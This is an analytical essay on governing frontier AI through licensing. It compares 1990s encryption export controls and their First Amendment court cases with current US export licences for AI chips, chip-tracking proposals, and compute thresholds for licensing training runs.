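Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a protest. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily make a cipher out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. The State Department nevertheless told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish it. It said the same of his academic paper, but reversed its decision on the paper after he sued in 1995.

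The case concerned source code, the text of a program in a language people can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, applied because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that licensing was a "prior restraint", a way for the government to stop speech before publication, and lacked the safeguards such a system needs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

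Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He argued that exporting encryption source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code for encrypting messages and few are interested in reading it.

The *Bernstein* majority called its holding narrow, said that much software is surely not expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, so the decision does not show that all code is speech, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The decision is also not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein's renewed challenge failed in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

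Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a more durable ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh this protection. The government must show that the harm it fears is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption controls met this standard. The rules had just changed, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

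More recently, the Third Circuit considered computer files for 3D-printing guns in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). It held that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use falls outside the First Amendment. Everytown Law, a gun-control group, explains that anyone who claims protection has to show an expressive use. In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026), which publishes the files, asked the Supreme Court to settle when the First Amendment covers code, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

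### Would a licence for AI models survive?

How far the First Amendment limits licensing depends partly on what the licence covers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect it to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, the numbers learned in training. A model may have trillions of weights, and nobody reads them to learn its developer's ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

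Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the court left that question open, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest. The Third Circuit's treatment of functional code supports it better, at least until the Supreme Court takes up the issue.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, takes the opposite view, based on what models produce. He argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of their source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and design guardrails. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech". These arguments are strongest against a licence that depends on what a model may write, and seem much weaker against a requirement to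 protect the weights from theft, which would apply whatever the model wrote.

Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, a licensing law could survive. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The encryption rules lacked at least the first three. Courts would also ask whether the law depends on content. If it doesn't, the government must show that the law is substantially related to an important interest, such as public safety. If officials can refuse a licence because a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon, a court may require the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show.

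Mark and Scher think a carefully written law could meet even the stricter standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States.

Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to defend. To stop publication, the government would have to show that publishing the research would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A court found such a danger in 1979, when it stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject.

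In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system because nobody yet knows whether weights are speech. That seems sensible, since protections such as a deadline and a right of appeal would also make the system fairer to developers. A licence to train a model should be easier to defend than a licence to release one, because it would regulate the use of computer hardware before there was any model to publish. Mark and Scher place that use outside the First Amendment.

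### What the controls achieved

Vermeer calls the history of encryption controls a cautionary tale, but concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world. Motivated users could still get it, but most people use whatever comes with their software, and in the 1990s a few American companies supplied most of the world's browsers and operating systems. These companies needed licences because they wanted to sell openly. Someone who preferred PGP had to persuade their correspondents to install it too.

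The controls therefore probably kept strong encryption from becoming the default for several years, and left the NSA able to read more messages. It is hard to judge from outside the agency how useful those messages were. Cost and lack of interest must also have delayed encryption, because about half of the web pages that Firefox users loaded in early 2017 were still unencrypted, long after the government had relaxed the export rules.

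The delay also made Americans less secure. Some companies sold the weak version at home because maintaining two versions was expensive. Internet standards kept an "export-grade" option for weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use it. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

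Some of the system still exists. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), exporters must send annual reports on certain encryption products to both the Commerce Department and the NSA. They report twice a year on more sensitive items, such as network infrastructure and unpublished source code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a 30-day classification request for the more sensitive products. Most mass-market products have been exempt from annual reporting since March 2021, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The government has largely given up on preventing the spread of encryption but still collects information about who exports the more sensitive kinds.

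### Ciphers and frontier models

The officials who controlled encryption had no opportunity to intervene before someone wrote a cipher, because one capable person could do it on an ordinary computer. Training a frontier AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and requires thousands of specialised chips. Only a few organisations can afford this, and most are companies with offices, customers and lawyers, so a licensing authority could reach them before they made the model.

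This advantage shrinks once training is finished. A trained model is a file, and if it is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and copy them, much as people copied PGP. If a licensing rule kept American models off the market, foreign developers could also replace them, provided they had enough computing power to train their own. The history of encryption supports Vermeer's doubts about controlling nonphysical assets, but it offers little evidence about whether governments can license training.

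Licensing may also be difficult when customers have alternatives. That is why they could refuse Clipper, which had government access built in. AI developers are more likely to accept expensive licence conditions if they cannot sell without a licence and their customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

Vermeer thinks the security risks from the spread of encryption were probably smaller than those now being discussed for AI. A greater danger could justify a stricter rule, and good evidence of that danger would help the government defend the rule in court.

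### Encryption and the six tests

The encryption built into popular products was much easier to control than the code itself:

| Test | Encryption code | Popular products in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Rarely, because people can copy it privately | Yes, because companies advertise it |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Only until someone publishes it | Yes, by selling a weaker version |
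| Can an authority count it? | It can measure key length but not count copies | Roughly, from sales reports |
| Do few parties supply it? | No | Largely, for browsers and operating systems |
| Does it lack substitutes? | No | No, though many users never looked for one |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | No | No |

The last test was especially hard because a bank and a spy could use the same cipher. Officials could limit key length, but a key short enough for the NSA to break was too short to protect a bank.

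## Export licences for AI chips

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that frontier models need, or the machines that print them. Unlike an encryption program, a chip has to cross a border physically. For these two reasons, chips are the best candidate for AI's equivalent of fissile material. The United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about how well such licences work.

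### From lithography machine to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a chip factory, usually one belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon in dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chip also needs stacks of very fast memory right beside it. Server makers then assemble the chips into racks, which cloud companies install in data centres.

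| Step | Leading firm | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only commercial supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and a much larger share of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | More than half the market in 2025, with Samsung and Micron supplying nearly all the rest |
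| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | About 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 |
| Data centres | None | The United States had about three quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters in early 2025, and China about 15 per cent |

The market researchers TrendForce and Counterpoint estimated the shares for fabrication and memory, and the research group Epoch AI estimated those for chips and data centres. These shares will all change, but ASML's position has lasted longest. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML sold fewer than 50 of them in 2025, and the Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China.

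Data centres are the easiest step to see. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest ones from satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements, partly by counting the fans on their cooling equipment. In January 2026 it estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. But the 13 American sites in its first survey, published in November 2025, held only about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the rest was in smaller or less closely studied sites.

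### Comparing compute with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix to their paper. The two are alike mainly in how they are processed, since sand and uranium ore are both common and become scarce and valuable only after passing through a few very specialised plants. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, extends the comparison to equipment: non-proliferation rules restrict access to enrichment technology, and AI rules could similarly restrict access to advanced lithography.

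Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better chips and algorithms erode controls, that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that controls may push their targets to build a separate supply chain. Even controls that work could threaten personal privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs them. They therefore recommend technology that protects privacy and periodic reviews of the list of controlled hardware.

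Regulators would also find it harder to set a threshold for chips than for plutonium. Inspectors can define a significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change, but any equivalent number of chips would be out of date within a few years. Someone in Shanghai can also use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, whereas using plutonium requires physical possession. Obsolescence does help the regulator in one way, because a smuggled stock of chips loses much of its value once faster ones appear, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

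### How the licences work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also handles encryption, issues the licences. An exporter applies by telling BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so TSMC needs a BIS licence to send certain chips from Taiwan to China.

The rules define the controlled chips by what they can do. The main measure is simple:

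**Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits**

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by eight gives the chip a score of roughly 15,800. Chips that score 4,800 or more generally need a licence for export to China, as do some less powerful chips.

Nvidia designed chips for China to fit each version of the rules. The 2022 rules covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower links. BIS dropped the test of link speed in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 on BIS's measure of processing performance but has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer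 to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump later relaxed the controls on China itself. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), he said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25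 per cent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). One reason was that China had begun to license imports of the same chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States had apparently approved up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

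Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume.

This history counts against Suleyman's idea of using Nvidia's chips to make other countries accept rules on AI. A threat to withhold chips works only if the buyer wants them badly, and Beijing has shown it will refuse some to protect its own manufacturers. American policy has also been hard to predict. A Chinese company deciding in 2023 whether to wait for American chips or invest in domestic ones could not have guessed which American chips would be legal three years later.

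### The rules in force and the bill in Congress

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). BIS (2026) then issued a rule, effective 19 November, to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million,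 or about 760 H200 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Operators must add together the computing power of linked data centres that work as a single system, so they cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer's computing over several buildings.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Most sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

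Much depends on what counts as "knowing". An exporter who sells to a shell company may not learn who rents the chips, and a dishonest exporter can avoid asking. Banks have the same difficulty with money laundering, and governments have spent decades getting them to identify their customers.

Congress may go further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that it would also ban exports of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted.

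The tracking requirement comes from the Chip Security Act, which legislators introduced in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

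The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. Under the draft, the tracking could consist of signals from the chip, inspections or just statements by the company that holds it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. That version mentions "periodic" audits, but Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, rightly objects that owners can move chips before a visit they expect. Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice for this reason.

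### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips China has. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, now says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The two estimates cover different periods, but the width of the first range alone shows how poor the information is.

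The IAEA worries about measurement errors of 1 per cent at a plutonium plant, but chip regulators have no count of stock to compare with the records. They can find out how many chips Nvidia has sold, but nobody regularly checks where those chips are now. Ansari makes a similar point about export controls in general: they rely on someone being able to verify who is using a chip after its sale, but they provide no means of doing so.

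Prosecutors have found some large smuggling schemes. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), a Russian state outlet. These cases show that smugglers can operate on an industrial scale and that they can be caught, but a prosecution usually comes long after the chips have left.

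Renting has been another large source of computing power. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The figure roughly indicates how much Chinese customers relied on data centres abroad, although some may return once operators obtain licences. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them.

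Estimates of China's own production also vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026, roughly double its output in 2025. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, most of them faster than Huawei's. Chinese factories have to use an older kind of lithography machine, so they must expose the finest layers several times and throw away more faulty chips. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has also restricted since December 2024, limit their output too. Even so, James reports that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived.

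The effect on AI models is even harder to isolate. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chip controls probably account for part of that gap, but how much is unknown. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But American companies also had a head start and far more capital, and Chinese developers have learned from American models and published research.

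The lag between countries' best models also doesn't measure how much AI each country can run. A country short of chips may be able to train an excellent model but lack the capacity to run it for hundreds of millions of people or as thousands of automated researchers. If the controls have had a large effect, it may have been on how widely China can use AI, which model rankings would not show.

### Checking where chips are and what they do

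Engineers have proposed many ways to fill the gaps in these controls. Ansari reviews 20 of them and rates each by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Some of the most relevant ratings are these:

| Mechanism | What it would tell or allow an authority | Readiness |
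|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are there | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters are | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for versions that strongly resist tampering |
| On-chip attestation | What a chip has been running | Requires R&D |
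| On-chip metering | How much computation a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Requires R&D |
| Joint control by several governments | Block a training run until all agree | Speculative |

Counting chips is much easier than measuring plutonium in a pipe. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at a data centre but has secretly sold 500 of them. An inspector who picks 59 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 59 are present is about 0.95 to the power of 59, or 5 per cent. The inspector needs a reliable registry of serial numbers and must arrive before the company can borrow replacements.

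A location check uses the speed of light to work out the farthest a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take at least 17 milliseconds. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

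A quick reply to a location check shows that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another device. A slow reply is less conclusive, because the cause may be smuggling or just a congested network. Location checks also do little about renting, since a forbidden customer can rent a chip that stays where it is supposed to be.

Power use has a similar limitation. Meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but climate models and financial simulations also use a lot of electricity. Cloud companies can combine power readings with other signals, and Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be other work if AI training is rare. If a company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are AI training, a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds of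 job will catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

The more ambitious mechanisms would go inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that can prove to an outsider which software it is running, but the published designs do not yet work across many chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands. Metering would count each chip's operations, and an off-switch would disable the chip unless an authority kept renewing its licence. One design would put thousands of tiny locks on each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its area.

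The obstacle to metering is the time it would take. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and then four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034. By then manufacturing may have spread to countries that will not install it. Ansari advises aiming for chips that show evidence of tampering, much as the IAEA's seals do, rather than chips that are impossible to tamper with. This would be technically easier, but the political obstacle would remain, since few governments would want to depend on chips that a foreign power could switch off.

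### Chips in every industry

Enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, mainly in reactors and medicine, whereas hospitals, banks, car makers and film studios all use AI chips. Their ordinary work may look the same from outside as training a dangerous model. Critics therefore argue that requiring a licence for chips would amount to requiring one for doing business.

Supporters of controls reply that the licence need not cover most chips or users. Sastry and colleagues would confine it to industrial-scale computing, and the new limit on remote access does roughly that. A hospital that rents 50 chips falls far below the limit, as does a university department with 500 H200s, even if the university is Chinese. The rule also exempts some commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone.

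This answers the objection for small users but only partly for large ones. A company that needs 5,000 chips to search for new drugs is doing nothing more dangerous than one that needs 500, but it would still have to apply. BIS would also have to raise the limit over time. As chips improve, fewer of them will add up to 12 million, and a limit that covers only large clusters today will begin to cover ordinary companies. If BIS raises it too quickly, however, better algorithms may allow someone to do dangerous work with a cluster below the limit.

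### The six tests for chips and chipmaking machines

| Test | AI chips | EUV lithography machines |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes in large clusters, rarely in a smuggler's lorry | Yes |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Yes before the sale, with difficulty afterwards | Yes, and ASML has never sold one to China |
| Can an authority count it? | Yes at the factory, but there is no global registry | Yes, because ASML sells only a few dozen a year |
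| Do few parties supply it? | Yes, though Chinese makers are growing | Yes, only one |
| Does it lack substitutes? | No, but Chinese chips are slower and scarcer | Not entirely, since older machines can do some of the work at greater cost |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Mostly, if they cover only large clusters | No, because the same machines make chips for phones |

Lithography machines resemble enrichment plants more closely than chips resemble enriched uranium. Smuggled chips will be obsolete in a few years, whereas a country with its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can keep making new chips. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. If they succeed, American chip licences will do much less to delay China, however well BIS enforces them.

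## Permission for large training runs

Export licences control who may have AI chips. Under a training licensing system, a developer who already has the chips would need permission before starting any training run above a certain size. Regulators measure that size in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications in the run. Several laws already set thresholds in FLOP, but a developer who crosses one has to report, test or publish something and can then continue without permission.

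### Counting the computation

Developers can estimate the size of a run before they begin it:

**C ≈ 6ND**

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition to make the model's prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to improve the prediction.

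Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so:

**C ≈ 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The formula is approximate. N should count only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models are only a fraction of the total. The formula also leaves out some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model must write out attempts at problems before it can learn from them.

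An inspector could check the result against the hardware. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate 16,000 H100s, roughly what Meta used, would need 69 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one model at the same efficiency, it would complete the same training run in under 18 hours.

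Regulators have no established way to make this check. Ansari found that the European, American and British regimes all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Chip registries and data-centre inspections would help if governments set them up.

### Limits in existing law

| Law | Limit | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
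| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the same revenue test | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

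The American order had a lower limit for biology because models trained on genetic or protein sequences can be far smaller than chatbots and still worry biosecurity experts. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological limit but less than 3 per cent of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B. The lower limit ended with the order, and none of the other three laws has one.

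The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These powers are something like half a licence, because the Commission can take a model off the market but a developer needs no permit to train one or to start selling it.

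The state laws mainly require disclosure. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls California's the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with the revenue test, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The revenue test exempts small firms from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell, however large its training runs.

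New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). It is less certain whether either state law will last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

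### Proposals for a licence

In an early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes called for governments to set safety standards and make developers register. They also wanted governments to consider requiring licences to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them.

That September, two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The framework set no threshold in FLOP. The bill they introduced in 2025 set one at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the bill would control deployment rather than training. A developer could not release a model above the threshold without putting it through an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy.

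The most detailed plan for licensing the training itself is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model above a large compute threshold:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects at each stage. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then grants a "Training Authorization".
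2. During training, the regulator monitors the run. It also sets the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a permit with conditions on how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

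Developers would need permission before training because a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal the weights, or the developer might use the model internally without approval. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first permit has to rest on security arrangements and predictions. Developers can predict a model's average error quite well from its size and data, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills will appear. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends testing saved copies of the model during training to find out how predictable its progress is. I think the power to stop a run halfway, based on evidence, may be worth more than the power to refuse it at the start.

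Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a more gradual route. Companies would first notify the government of frontier runs, later submit a safety case, and eventually need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Governments would enforce this by controlling access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run, and a country without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced ones. Belfield expects the regulator to deal with only five to ten companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

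The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, wants to stop frontier development. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and accept monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. This hardware limit supports the training limit, because 16 H100s working at 40 per cent efficiency would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

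### How a fixed limit ages

All of these plans use computation as a stand-in for danger, and the amount of computation behind a given ability keeps falling. Suppose an ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If better methods reduce the requirement g-fold every year, then after t years the same ability costs:

**10²⁶ / gᵗ**

Estimates of g vary. Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a weighted average of that result and three others and gets about 2.5. Half the weight goes to an estimate of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the falling price of running open models, after removing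 the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate is good evidence about the efficiency of running models but only indirect evidence about the efficiency of training them.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for training of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That estimate includes gains from better data and the later stages of training, which the older studies mostly missed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, so it measures the progress of developers who are catching up with others.

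| g | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until the cost falls to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 2.0 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last row is hard to believe beyond the first year or so, because it would mean matching a frontier model with less computation than GPT-2 took in 2019. But even at the slowest rate, the computation needed for the same ability falls below Europe's limit within three years.

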